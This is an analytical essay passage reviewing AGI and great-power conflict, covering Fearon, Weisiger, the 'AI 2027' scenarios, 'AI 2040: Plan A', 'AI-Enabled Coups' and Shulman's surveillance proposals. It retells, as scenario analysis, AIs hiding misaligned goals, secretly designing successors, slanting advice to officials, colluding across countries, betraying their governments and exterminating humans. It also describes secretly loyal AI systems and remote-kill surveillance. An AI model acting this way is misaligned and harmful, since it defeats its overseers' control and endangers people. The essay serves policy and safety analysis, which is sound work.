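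In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. They warn that AGI might suddenly produce "decisive wonder weapons", help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, increase strategic instability, and "cause a systemic shift that alters the balance of global power", and that artificial agents might themselves threaten security. None of these five problems concerns what a country does with a rival it has beaten. The closest are the wonder weapons and the systemic shift, which concern only the balance of forces.

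Their paper can reasonably stop there. Mitre and Predd were advising American officials on dangers that might surprise them, and officials can prepare for a Chinese wonder weapon without planning how to rule China.

### Fearon on disarming a nuclear power

James Fearon, who set out the commitment problem in 1995, doubts that any wonder weapon would be decisive against a well-prepared nuclear power. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he follows Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons changed politics because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The US has thousands more warheads but hasn't been able to coerce North Korea into giving up its weapons.

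To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon argues that a first strike would require an enormous number of sensors, missiles, computers and people to work exactly as planned, and that nobody could rehearse it. If an attacker had to destroy 60 submarines and hidden launchers, with an independent 99% chance of destroying each, it would destroy all 60 only about 55% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, its chance of missing each target could be no more than about one in 6,000. A superintelligence might reach that standard, but Fearon doesn't see how it could reliably know that it had, because the calculation would depend on thousands of steps that it couldn't test together.

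The defender could also keep adopting new countermeasures. It could add decoys, put its submarines in large lakes where an enemy's navy can't follow them, or use missiles that change course unpredictably. It could also smuggle small bombs into the enemy's cities in advance, as traffickers do with drugs. Fearon points out that even an AGI couldn't predict a general's route if the general chose it by tossing a coin in private.

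Some of these measures are alarming, and Fearon acknowledges that restoring deterrence could be dangerous as well as costly. They would also take time, which the defender might not have if Aschenbrenner is right that a century of military progress could fit into less than a decade. Fearon thinks factories, organisations and training will slow the step from a brilliant idea to a working force. Aschenbrenner expects robots to do most of that work, which would shorten the delay for the leader but not for the country it threatens. Fearon argues that, at least for a first strike, replacing people with machines adds hardware and software that can fail. They disagree mainly about whether an automated economy could quickly build a huge, complicated system that works on first use.

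Fearon touches on rule after victory when he discusses cyberattacks. He writes that disabling an enemy's nuclear command would work only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to strike the weapons or overthrow the government. The enemy could build more weapons after a strike, so a monopolist would have to keep its rival disarmed for years, much as the UN tried to do in Iraq. Fearon doesn't describe how it would do this.

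He has little reason to describe what would follow overmatch, because he doubts it will arrive. He concludes that neither new weapons nor a richer economy "translates through military action to territorial or government control", at least against a nuclear-armed state.

His argument does leave room for subnuclear dominance. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a conflict between great powers resembled a wrestling match, decided by size and strength. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the prize may win. China would presumably accept a very high risk to keep the Communist Party in power, and a lower one to keep one laboratory open. A much stronger United States might therefore obtain some limits on Chinese AI even if Fearon is right, provided Beijing didn't see them as a threat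 to its survival.

Fearon also gives a reason to doubt that AGI would make governing easy. Large policy changes require great numbers of people to change what they do every day, and those people have conflicting aims and private information. He is thinking of matters such as weapons production, but his point should apply at least as strongly in a conquered country. He admits that there would be little defence against an AGI that could make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted, but he finds the idea fanciful and expects more distrust and division instead.

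### The fear of a monopoly

If Fearon is right, MAIM guards against a monopoly that nobody is likely to gain. Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of an unbeatable rival could still start a war. His chapter describes how a government can discourage a rival from attacking by protecting its AI projects, threatening retaliation or offering reassurance and rewards. Among the powers that enthusiasts expect from AGI, he lists tools that can "manipulate and reprogram adversary political systems". Such tools would in effect let one country rule another without occupying it, but he mentions them only as a hypothesis that might frighten a rival.

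The collection's other two contributors also focus on the period before anyone wins. Sarah Kreps worries most about an "extended period of technological ambiguity" in which governments misjudge one another, and thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because it makes companies and countries cut corners.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss Fearon's doubts alongside the fear of a disarming strike. They write that a state with a decisive advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", then warn that a superintelligence beyond human control might put itself at the top. Hierarchy is a political outcome, so their account goes a step beyond the balance of forces, but they don't say whether the state at the top would govern other countries, collect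 tribute from them or only forbid them a few things.

### After a decisive battle

Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, says more about the aftermath of victory in his essay for Perry World House, *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. Most of the essay explains why AGI might not bring easy victories. Opponents learn to act unpredictably, so even the best plan remains a gamble. Armies in Ukraine have answered new drones with jamming and nets.

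He then supposes that one side wins decisively anyway. He writes that the political limits on what it could achieve "would not disappear" and might even become more pronounced. He points out that "insufficient military capacity was not the reason" the US failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq.

Weisiger's most useful argument is about persuasion. He doesn't believe that any message, however well phrased, could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. People who knew the victor had AGI would also suspect that any message that suited the victor was propaganda, and he expects this to harden nationalist resistance. A victor might honestly promise to spare officials who cooperated and find that nobody believed it, especially if it was known for brilliant persuasion. Fearon's commitment problem would then affect ordinary officials as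 well as governments.

Weisiger's examples don't settle the matter. The US had limited patience in Afghanistan and Iraq, and its troops there were human. A victor with an almost unlimited supply of machines might never lose patience. Resistance isn't always in people's core interests either, as when most Danes submitted to the Germans in 1940. Still, Weisiger's argument shows that anyone who believes in machine rule would have to explain how the machines would get people to cooperate when those people trusted nothing they were told.

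Weisiger doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would let a country win its everyday disputes, because nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. During the American monopoly after 1945, the Soviet Union helped communist governments take power across most of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. But the American arsenal was small at first, and Washington never threatened to destroy Moscow unless the Soviet army withdrew, so a more ruthless country might have gained more from its monopoly.

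## "AI 2027" (2025): two endings and what each does with the losing side

Fearon and Weisiger both doubt that a lead in AI would give one country control over another's government. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which it does. In one of its two endings, China's government falls without a war and countries join a world government that the United States controls. In the other, an AI that no government controls wins and kills almost everyone.

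"AI 2027" follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. By September 2027 OpenBrain depends on an AI called Agent-4 for its research. Its safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers didn't intend, and is hiding those goals. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending. "AI 2027" presents the scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation, and doesn't endorse many of the choices in either ending.

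### The race ending: a ruler that people trust

In November 2027 the General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party understands that advanced AI could let the US "easily cause regime change" in China. He also fears that the AIs are slipping out of human control, so he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when he is winning, and the US rejects the offer and keeps racing. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to offer terms once China knew it was losing, but in "AI 2027" China makes the offer.

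"AI 2027" doesn't explain at this point how the US would change China's regime, and in this ending the US never gets the chance. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials and soon knows everything important that happens in the government. It trades favours, slants its advice and breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure nobody will catch it. It could perhaps launch a coup at once, but it waits because humans might still shut it down and they have nuclear weapons.

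Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because officials already want to believe that the AI is safe and that China is close behind. Weisiger's objection that a conquered people would distrust whatever the victor told them doesn't apply here, because the officials don't know they have been conquered and think Agent-5 works for them.

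China's most advanced AI, DeepCent-2, is misaligned too. It recognises what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other against the humans. Each AI persuades its own country's generals that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries build robot factories and drone armies. In 2029 the two governments agree to end the arms race and replace both AIs with a new one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want America and China to flourish. Both countries replace their old AIs under international monitoring.

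The treaty is a sham because Consensus-1 inherits the goals of the two misaligned AIs. Unlike the inspectors in Iraq, who could not prove that the weapons were gone, the treaty's monitors successfully verify the replacement. This does not help the humans, because confirming that the right program is running on the chips does not show what it will do once it has no rival.

For a while people live very well, with cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and a luxurious basic income. Leaders and managers keep their jobs, though the AIs do the real work. Everybody knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but each peaceful week makes it seem less likely that they will. People who object can post angry messages online, but the AIs have captured political institutions so thoroughly that organised resistance would be hopeless.

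This is indirect rule, and it needs little force. Human officials carry out the AI's wishes because they take them for good advice, and prosperity keeps most other people content. In early 2030, when its robot economy has run out of room, Consensus-1 still asks for permission to expand into areas where people live. About three months later it decides that the remaining humans are too much of an impediment. It releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the survivors.

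Schelling noted that brute force is enough for extermination. Consensus-1 and its predecessors need human cooperation while humans still hold the land, the factories and the nuclear weapons. Once humans lose these, the AIs have no reason to keep governing them. "AI 2027" says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future, so the AIs' rule over them lasts about two and a half years. The only subjects left are human-like creatures that the AI has bred to sit in offices and approve of everything it does.

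The race ending therefore does address how long rule after victory lasts, but its answer is no help to a human victor who wants the defeated country to survive. It also shows how somebody could control a government for years without its officials noticing. The American victory over China in the slowdown ending depends on the same idea.

### The slowdown ending: "We win, they lose"

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 off and returns to simpler systems whose reasoning humans can read. The President merges the leading American AI projects, which gives OpenBrain half of the world's AI computing power. By January 2028 it has an AI with the goals its makers intended. DeepCent can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a hasty alignment method that only appears to work.

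In February the President asks Safer-3, the latest American AI, what to do about China. It describes three strategies:

- Do nothing, and let China gain an overwhelming advantage by putting its own AIs to work in its army and economy.
- Race hard, until the US can crush China militarily or "destroy them from the inside without firing a shot". China might see this coming and start a war, possibly a nuclear one.
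- Make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants and leaves more time to manage the new technology.

The President chooses the second, under the slogan "We win, they lose", which "AI 2027" takes from the investor Marc Andreessen. He reasons that China may not go to war, and that if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. This is a weak argument for taking such a large risk. China's leaders were already considering war in December if they couldn't get a mutual slowdown, and in Fearon's model a state in their position has good reason to fight before it gets weaker. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention vague Chinese threats but don't explain why China doesn't carry them out.

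At a summit in June, the Americans tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the system. The Chinese suspect a trick and agree only to have older Chinese models build and run a set of tests the Americans designed. DeepCent-2 passes. The American diplomats ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at the data centres where the tests ran, but to no effect.

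### A bargain between two machines

In July DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4, the newest American AI, and admits that it doesn't care about China and would betray the Chinese population for little in return. It wants to accumulate power and computers, and to do research among the stars. Safer-4 is loyal to its American masters and stronger than DeepCent-2, so it gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. If Safer-4 wants to overthrow China's government and install an American puppet state, DeepCent-2 will agree in return for a few percent more of those resources.

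Kokotajlo argued years earlier that an AI conqueror would have local help, as Cortés did. In "AI 2027", the loser's own AI provides that help in exchange for a share of outer space.

The two AIs don't trust each other, so they agree on a way to enforce the bargain. They invent a public peace treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want. To guarantee it, they will together design a new AI, again called Consensus-1, and chips that can run nothing else. Both countries will replace their old chips a few at a time, under international monitoring. The Chinese government doesn't know that Consensus-1 will also enforce the secret bargain, but the White House does, because Safer-4 accurately reports the whole conversation to it.

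An appendix explains why neither side would break the treaty halfway through replacing its chips. If Beijing changed its mind after 30% of China's chips had been replaced, it would have to fight all of America's machines as well as 30% of its own. Once most of the chips on both sides run the new AI, a hidden data centre is a danger to its owner too, because the owner's own infrastructure must find and report it.

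"AI 2027" also discusses a simpler treaty, under which both countries switch off their AI chips. Inspectors can easily see whether a chip is on, but each side would assume that the other had hidden some. A secret cluster with 5% of the earlier computing power could do research only about 5% as fast, so cheating would matter little at first, but over many years it would favour whichever country was better at smuggling and spying. The replacement scheme avoids this by keeping large, monitored data centres running, which the small secret ones can't match.

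This is the most developed plan for verification in any of the scenarios and essays of 2024 and 2025. It also shows how badly a weaker country could misjudge such a plan. Aschenbrenner told Patel that AIs would help to enforce a deal with China. In this scenario they do, but one of them has already betrayed China. Because China accepts enforcement by a machine instead of a promise, it is less able to resist than it would have been if the other side had broken a promise.

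### How China's government falls

The treaty works, the arms race slows and the American Vice President wins the 2028 election. In 2029 robots become common and poverty disappears, even in developing countries. The American government runs a superintelligent surveillance system "which some would call dystopian", but mostly uses it to fight real crime.

"AI 2027" covers the end of Communist rule in one short paragraph. Around 2030 there are "surprisingly widespread" pro-democracy protests in China. The Party tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage the effort, and its leaders realise that DeepCent-2 must have betrayed them. The protests then grow into a "magnificently orchestrated, bloodless, and drone-assisted coup" that the American and Chinese AIs had been planning for years, and democratic elections follow.

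Similar events take place in other countries, and other international conflicts die down or end in America's favour. Countries then join a "highly-federalized world government under United Nations branding but obvious US control". After that, people start to settle the solar system.

The five questions separate the parts of this victory that the authors explain from the parts that they only assert.

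| Question | Explained | Asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | In 2028 both countries end the arms race and replace their chips | In 2030 China becomes a democracy, and countries accept American leadership of a world government |
| Agents | China's AI changes sides because it doesn't care about China and gets a share of space | Enough citizens protest, and no police or soldiers stop the coup |
| Verification | Monitors check the chips, and AIs search for hidden data centres | Elected governments stay within the limits that the US wants |
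| Enforcement | A country that breaks the treaty has to fight its own machines | Other countries' disputes end in America's favour |
| Duration | Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any later orders or retraining | American control lasts, and people go on accepting it |

The events that AI 2027 explains mostly happen in 2028, while those it asserts without explanation mostly happen in or after 2030. It carefully explains how the US makes China's machines change sides but says almost nothing about how the people behave. The drones, for instance, could be carrying messages to protesters, blocking army vehicles or threatening to shoot the Politburo. If the coup depended on that threat, it would be bloodless only because its victims gave in.

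In free elections, Chinese voters might well dislike the Party and still choose a nationalist government that rejected an American-led world government. In January 2006 Palestinian voters gave Hamas a majority of seats in elections the US had encouraged. A victor that allows such elections has to accept a result it hates or interfere with the vote. Either the world government is less firmly under American control than "AI 2027" suggests, or Chinese democracy is less free.

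It is also unclear who would rule on the American side. The superintelligence answers to the Oversight Committee, which has between ten and twenty members, about half of them technology executives and half government officials, including the President. In a separate summary, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario, labels the outcome an "OpenBrain Committee takeover". An appendix considers it plausible that the committee would gradually give up power to Congress and then the public, but also that it would keep power permanently, perhaps behind elections that look democratic. "Obvious US control" could therefore mean control by American voters or by a small, mostly unelected committee.

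### What has to go right for the victor

The slowdown ending offers an answer to the problem of finding enough local people to run a defeated country, which the other essays mostly avoid. An occupier of Iraq needed hundreds of thousands of Iraqis to hold the country. If China had already given its police work, communications and weapons to one AI, a victor that won over that AI would get most of a working state at once. It wouldn't have to train large numbers of local police or find a governor whom people would obey. But this would require several conditions to hold at the same time.

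The bloodless coup in "AI 2027" requires China to depend very deeply on its AI. "AI 2027" argues that it might, because a country that kept slow humans in charge would fall behind in the race. But a government obsessed with its own survival would also have reasons to keep some of its forces independent of AI. In June 1989 the Party cleared Tiananmen Square with soldiers, rifles and tanks that needed no AI, and Saddam Hussein survived the uprisings of 1991 with similar forces. If the Party kept one large force of human soldiers with weapons that worked offline, DeepCent-2's betrayal might lead to a civil war instead. If some of the nuclear missiles also stayed in human hands, the Party's leaders might threaten to use them when they understood what was happening.

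The happier ending of "AI 2027" requires the American AI to be loyal to its masters and the Chinese AI to be disloyal. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that this ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. If both AIs are disloyal, their bargain leads to the race ending. If both are loyal, the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, never makes its offer, and China's automated police make the Party harder to overthrow than ever. The US would again have to choose between a deal and a war. In an appendix on power grabs, Kokotajlo and colleagues share Aschenbrenner's fear of a dictator with loyal AIs.

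The US could also be the country whose AI is disloyal. China's AI could then make a deal with the American one and take over Washington in the same way. The advantage goes to the side that solved alignment, which may not be the side with more computers, so both governments have good reason to fear such a deal and not to count on one.

A misaligned Chinese AI must also be willing to betray China in exchange for something the US can spare. DeepCent-2 is unusually easy to bargain with because it is indifferent to China and mostly wants things far from Earth. An AI with a stronger interest in Earth might demand land, power stations or a lasting say in how China is run. It would then resemble one of Spain's allies in Mexico more than a bribed official, and the victor would have to share power with it.

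The bargain between the AIs also has to be enforceable. DeepCent-2 delivers China by 2030 but collects its share of space over centuries, so as the weaker party it faces Fearon's commitment problem. Consensus-1 is supposed to solve this by enforcing the terms whatever anyone orders later. But each AI can rely on Consensus-1 only if it is sure that the other hasn't slipped something into the design. "AI 2027" says that once people know how to align a superintelligence to a set of rules, aligning one to a treaty will be easy. That may be true of writing the treaty into the AI, but DeepCent-2 would also need a way to check a design that Safer-4, the more capable of the two, had helped to write. If it had doubts, it would have good reason to keep some hidden control over China's machines after the coup, as insurance.

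If the enforcement works, it also binds the winner. A later Congress might not want a misaligned AI to own part of the universe, but it couldn't take that part back.

Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese dependence, Chinese misalignment, American alignment and an enforceable bargain each have a 70% chance and don't affect one another. The chance of all four happening would then be only about 24%. Any story this detailed is improbable, and "AI 2027" presents its own as one path among many, so the low figure isn't a flaw in the forecast. But it would be a serious objection to a president choosing "We win, they lose" and relying on this outcome.

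### Buterin's second-strongest AI

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questioned whether an AI could defeat everybody so easily. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* summarizes his July 2025 reply as arguing that defensive technology would probably improve alongside AI. In that reply, *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) notes that the scenario has tiny robots and vast solar collectors in space emerging by 2030. If the strongest AI can turn the world's forests and fields into factories by then, he writes, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. He also imagines microscopic air filters inside people's noses and lungs.

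He was writing about protection from engineered diseases, but his argument should also apply to conquest. A country a few months behind in AI would still be far more advanced than any country today. It could use its AI to find intruders in its networks, hide its missile launchers and build drones. The defender would no longer be working at human speed, which supports Fearon's view of its chances.

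Buterin's argument is strong against a single hostile AI but much weaker if the leading AIs cooperate against the humans who depend on them. In the race ending, the second-strongest AI, DeepCent-2, has already joined the strongest, and in the slowdown ending it changes sides as well. Air filters won't protect anyone if the AI that installs them is working for the attacker. He would need several capable AIs, under different owners, that didn't all have the same flaw.

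In *AI #125*, Zvi called Buterin's critiques good, and both he and Kokotajlo responded to them. Kokotajlo also posted Buterin's reply on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and argued about it at length with readers in the comments. According to *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, a blogger's version of the scenario, Kokotajlo agreed that people could build more defensive technology if AI took longer to arrive. But he doesn't expect it to take much longer. In July 2026, his median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

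### "AI 2040: Plan A": a deal with no winner

The authors promised in 2025 to publish recommendations quite different from either ending. They did so in July 2026 with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a second long scenario subtitled "Plan A". They call it a recommendation, not a prediction, and "the least bad plan we currently know of". The EA Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists six authors, including Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Dean from the first scenario.

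In Plan A, the US and China agree to slow down before either has won. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the authors want this slowdown to be "verified" and part of a deal between all the major powers. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. No one becomes strong enough to dictate terms to the others, so the question of how to rule a defeated country arises only if the deal fails.

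Kokotajlo explained the plan in an interview with 80,000 Hours at the end of July 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plan's first principle is to buy time by banning the rapid, self-accelerating research that drives both endings of the earlier scenario. The deal would also let companies in several countries catch up with the leader, so that no one had a monopoly. That would provide some of the independent AIs that Buterin's argument depends on.

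Its transparency rules go well beyond chip inspections and would require companies to publish what happens in the data centres where they train their most advanced systems, including the designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Outsiders could then look for dangerous methods and hidden loyalties, such as an AI that secretly obeys its company's chief executive. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries would check what those companies were doing.

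Kokotajlo and his co-authors think this is practical because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. They estimate that the checking equipment would cost less than $10 billion at first, and later perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre. They expect any secret project run on smuggled chips to fall behind the public ones. Publishing the research would also reveal new algorithms, which are a weak point of MAIM. But a government determined to cheat would still keep its best algorithm secret while using everyone else's published research.

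The slowdown also creates a new danger, because companies would go on building data centres during the decade of restraint. If the deal collapsed, the race would restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes how the plan tries to prevent this through what it calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The US puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips stop working unless China keeps sending them encrypted messages. China puts its data centres in Canada, and its chips depend on messages from the US. If either country detects that the other has broken the deal, it can stop the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

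These data centres serve as hostages. The plan deals with the commitment problem better than Aschenbrenner's guarantee does, because neither side has to believe that a stronger rival will restrain itself. Both sides limit their own strength, a step Fearon had suggested for the stronger side. A strike on a data centre in Mongolia would not hit American soil, which is meant to let China destroy it without killing anyone or starting a world war. In principle, China could also withhold messages from a few chips and resume them later, which would be a much better response to a minor violation than a missile.

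The Forethought essay argues that the extra computing power could leave the world worse off. If a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an explosion of AI research, a decade of building under Plan A could make one possible. The outcome would then depend on whether the data centres held hostage were destroyed in time. The US might find a way to run its chips without China's permission, or China might hesitate because it would lose its own data centres in return. Mongolia and Canada would also have to agree to host data centres that could become targets.

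A critique on LessWrong, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan is only half a deal because it details how to make computers visible to governments and let each side destroy the other's, but includes no procedures for making decisions. American and Chinese experts might disagree in good faith about whether a new system was safe, and a right to wreck each other's data centres wouldn't help them work out who was correct. Judging by the interview, Kokotajlo would probably answer that he doesn't imagine a fixed list of rules. He compares the deal to the alliance between the US and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when their staffs were constantly in touch about the details. That alliance had a common enemy, and it fell apart within a few years of Germany's defeat. Plan A would need both governments to keep seeing uncontrolled AI as a common enemy for more than a decade.

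Domestic politics could also be an obstacle. A reader of the authors' announcement thought they had assumed that American leaders would share the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. He also expected a government that believed in superintelligence to take over the private companies developing it. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects the regulation to slow China too, because Chinese developers build on American progress. Aschenbrenner wanted nearly the opposite order, with the US getting far ahead before it negotiated.

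Plan A, or something like it, has a 5–20% chance of happening, according to its authors. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has changed his mind once about how likely policymakers are to adopt it, so the range may move again. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if they adopt it, and compares that to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together these figures imply only about a 4–17% chance that the world both follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo still prefers it to the alternatives because he thinks that people are more likely than not to lose control of AI on the present course.

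## Whether machines could replace occupiers and local collaborators

In the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", the United States brings down China's government by winning over the AI that the Communist Party relies on. A victor could not do this to a government whose police and army were still human. It would have to hold the country with its own soldiers and run it through local officials, as past occupiers have, or send machines that could do both jobs. Several authors argue that AI will free rulers from depending on other people, but most of them are thinking of a ruler's own country, or of AIs that seize power for themselves.

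### Why a dictator still needs people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of rule by machine. It starts from the fact that every dictator needs soldiers to fire on a crowd, civil servants to carry out decrees and a workforce to produce the wealth he spends, and any of these people can refuse. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, one of the paper's examples, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left their jobs rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Soldiers have often refused to join coups. A ruler therefore has to keep earning support, which spreads some power through society even under a dictatorship.

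Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could end this dependence. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. An AI company's chief executive could make one generation of AI secretly loyal to himself and have it pass that loyalty to the next, until secretly loyal systems ran the army's robots. A small group could keep superhuman skill in hacking, weapons design and political strategy to itself. After the takeover, machines would do the work of anyone who went on strike, and the new ruler could dismiss even the people who had helped him.

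Nobody has such systems yet. Davidson and his co-authors assume AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run between one million and 10 billion human-level systems at once, and they think the upper end is more plausible. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a human brain does.

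### From a coup at home to a country abroad

"AI-Enabled Coups" is about taking over one's own state, but Davidson and colleagues write that a coup in the leading country could eventually give its leaders control of the rest of the world. A footnote lists the means: stopping other countries from building powerful AI, inventing weapons that overturn the military balance, growing faster than everyone else and capturing solar energy in space. These would make a country dominant, but none of them is a way to govern a foreign city such as Shanghai.

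Some of the argument also applies to occupation, since a robot that would fire on its ruler's own citizens would presumably fire on foreigners too. Davidson and his co-authors tentatively suggest a safeguard under which fully autonomous weapons must never fire on domestic citizens, although armies could still use them in foreign countries. Such a rule might protect Americans from a coup but leave the people of a defeated country exposed, because a democracy could obey it and still use machines to rule them.

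Machines that always obey would help rulers less in occupying a foreign country than in controlling their own, because the risk of soldiers refusing orders has always been a weaker check on rulers abroad. Soldiers have often balked at shooting their own countrymen, but occupations have seldom failed because the occupier's troops disobeyed. The Americans in Iraq mostly obeyed orders, but the cost, the length of the war and the difficulty of knowing whom to trust wore them down.

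A president who stages a coup also starts with advantages a foreign victor lacks, including command of part of the army and control of the tax records, police files and courts. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough for some coups, if they could keep other forces from intervening. Coups often succeed by looking inevitable, because people who expect to lose don't resist. A foreign victor might find the files wiped, and would deal with officials who knew that working for it meant serving the enemy.

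Secret loyalties in AI systems could give a foreign power some of the local control it lacks. Davidson and his co-authors include foreign adversaries among those who might plant them. China builds its own AI, but many smaller countries will probably import theirs from China or the US. In a crisis, one of them might discover that the seller controlled its police drones. A foreign power might therefore first rule through machines in a country it had not needed to defeat.

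Strikes would also give workers less leverage. Davidson and colleagues compare AI revenue to oil revenue, which makes governments less accountable because they don't depend on taxing their citizens. A victor that relied on its own robots would need even less from people abroad. It would lose nothing from a general strike in a defeated country, but it would also have less reason to care what happened to the strikers.

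### Shulman's answer to Afghanistan

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, has described how machines might control people who resist. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, from June 2023, Patel reminded him that the Taliban and the Vietcong had beaten the US with old weapons. Shulman replied that in both wars the Americans could destroy any fixed position, but couldn't easily suppress local violence between individuals, given the ethical, legal and reputational limits on their conduct. He thought AI would be "overwhelmingly strong" at suppressing such violence.

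Shulman's account begins after a government has surrendered and the victor controls the skies. AI systems could watch and listen to people through the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones. He then borrows an idea that Max Tegmark described in *Life 3.0* as a future to avoid. Everyone would wear a device that can kill them by remote control, so the machines would detect any rebellion and end it at once. Satellites and other sensors would track down anybody without a device. Shulman was mainly discussing AIs that had seized power for themselves, but he said an insurgency would fail just as surely if human authorities misused the same tools.

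This is a much better answer than Aschenbrenner's remark about bombing the whole of Afghanistan, because it leaves the country's people alive and forces them to obey. It also meets one of Schelling's conditions for coercion, since it threatens only the individual who rebels.

It meets that condition only if the machines are rarely wrong. Suppose 100,000 people in a country of 1.4 billion are plotting, and the system judges both plotters and innocent people correctly 99.9% of the time. It would catch nearly all the plotters, but it would also accuse about 1.4 million innocent people, or 93% of everyone accused. A second test would cut that to about 1,400 innocent people if its errors were independent of the first test's, but two similar AIs listening to the same recordings would tend to make the same mistakes. If the punishment were immediate death, obedient people would have good reason to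 fear being killed anyway.

Watching everyone closely might also be expensive. One human-level AI for each person in China would mean running 1.4 billion of them day and night. That is towards the upper end of the range Davidson and colleagues give for a single company in 2030. The victor could save a lot by having simple programs do most of the listening and pass on only what looked suspicious.

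Fear of instant death would probably stop people from planting bombs. It is less clear that fear would make an engineer do good work, or stop her from thinking about a forbidden algorithm on a walk. It is much easier to see on camera that she smashed a machine than to work out whether she is slow because she is tired, incompetent or disloyal.

Shulman still expected local allies to matter early on. He told Patel that human factions pursuing their own interests might do much of the subjugating of humanity, as the Aztecs' enemies did for Spain. An AI that could make its allies much stronger would need fewer of them. Shulman pointed out that Spain gradually subjugated its allies too. "AI-Enabled Coups" describes a new ruler who replaces his supporters with machines. A Chinese general thinking of changing sides could foresee this, and he would have little reason to trust the promises of a victor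 that would no longer need him in two years.

### Keeping the same aims for a million years

Shulman also co-wrote the best-known argument that such rule could last. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) attributes the instability of past regimes to causes that include foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and changes in technology or society that favoured new values. AGI could remove most of these causes. A computer can store a detailed statement of a ruler's aims, copy it to many places and correct any errors, so the aims never have to pass from one generation to the next. Institutions today can delegate work only to people, who have aims of their own, whereas AGI could do everything an institution needs to survive. The paper concludes that such an institution could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

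They claim only that this would be possible, and they discuss separately whether it is likely or desirable. The institution they describe also starts with the backing of most of the world's economic and military powers and the means to defend itself. A victor that has just disarmed China and hasn't settled who will run the ministries is not yet in that position.

The argument also depends on AI systems having the goals their makers intended and keeping them. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling one another. An AI's values might turn out to be a loose collection of habits that new experience can change, as human values seem to be, and a century of policing a foreign country would bring a lot of new experience. The institution could keep unchanged copies of its first AIs and consult them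 when in doubt. That should help detect and correct changes in values, but if the first AIs had the wrong values, consulting them would preserve the error.

If the machines do stay loyal, a democracy would have to decide whether its policy should outlast its own elections. A president who wanted a permanent ban on Chinese superintelligence could order the machines to ignore any later president who tried to lift it, but this would take the decision away from American voters as well as Chinese ones. Davidson and colleagues mention a gentler version. A dictator who controls only one country couldn't lock in his rule if outsiders were able to intervene, but countries could sign non-interference treaties "that are themselves locked-in". Such a treaty would make Aschenbrenner's guarantee to China believable, because no later American government could break it. It would also protect the Chinese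 government that signed it, however badly it treated its people, for as long as the machines lasted.

### How human occupiers have done

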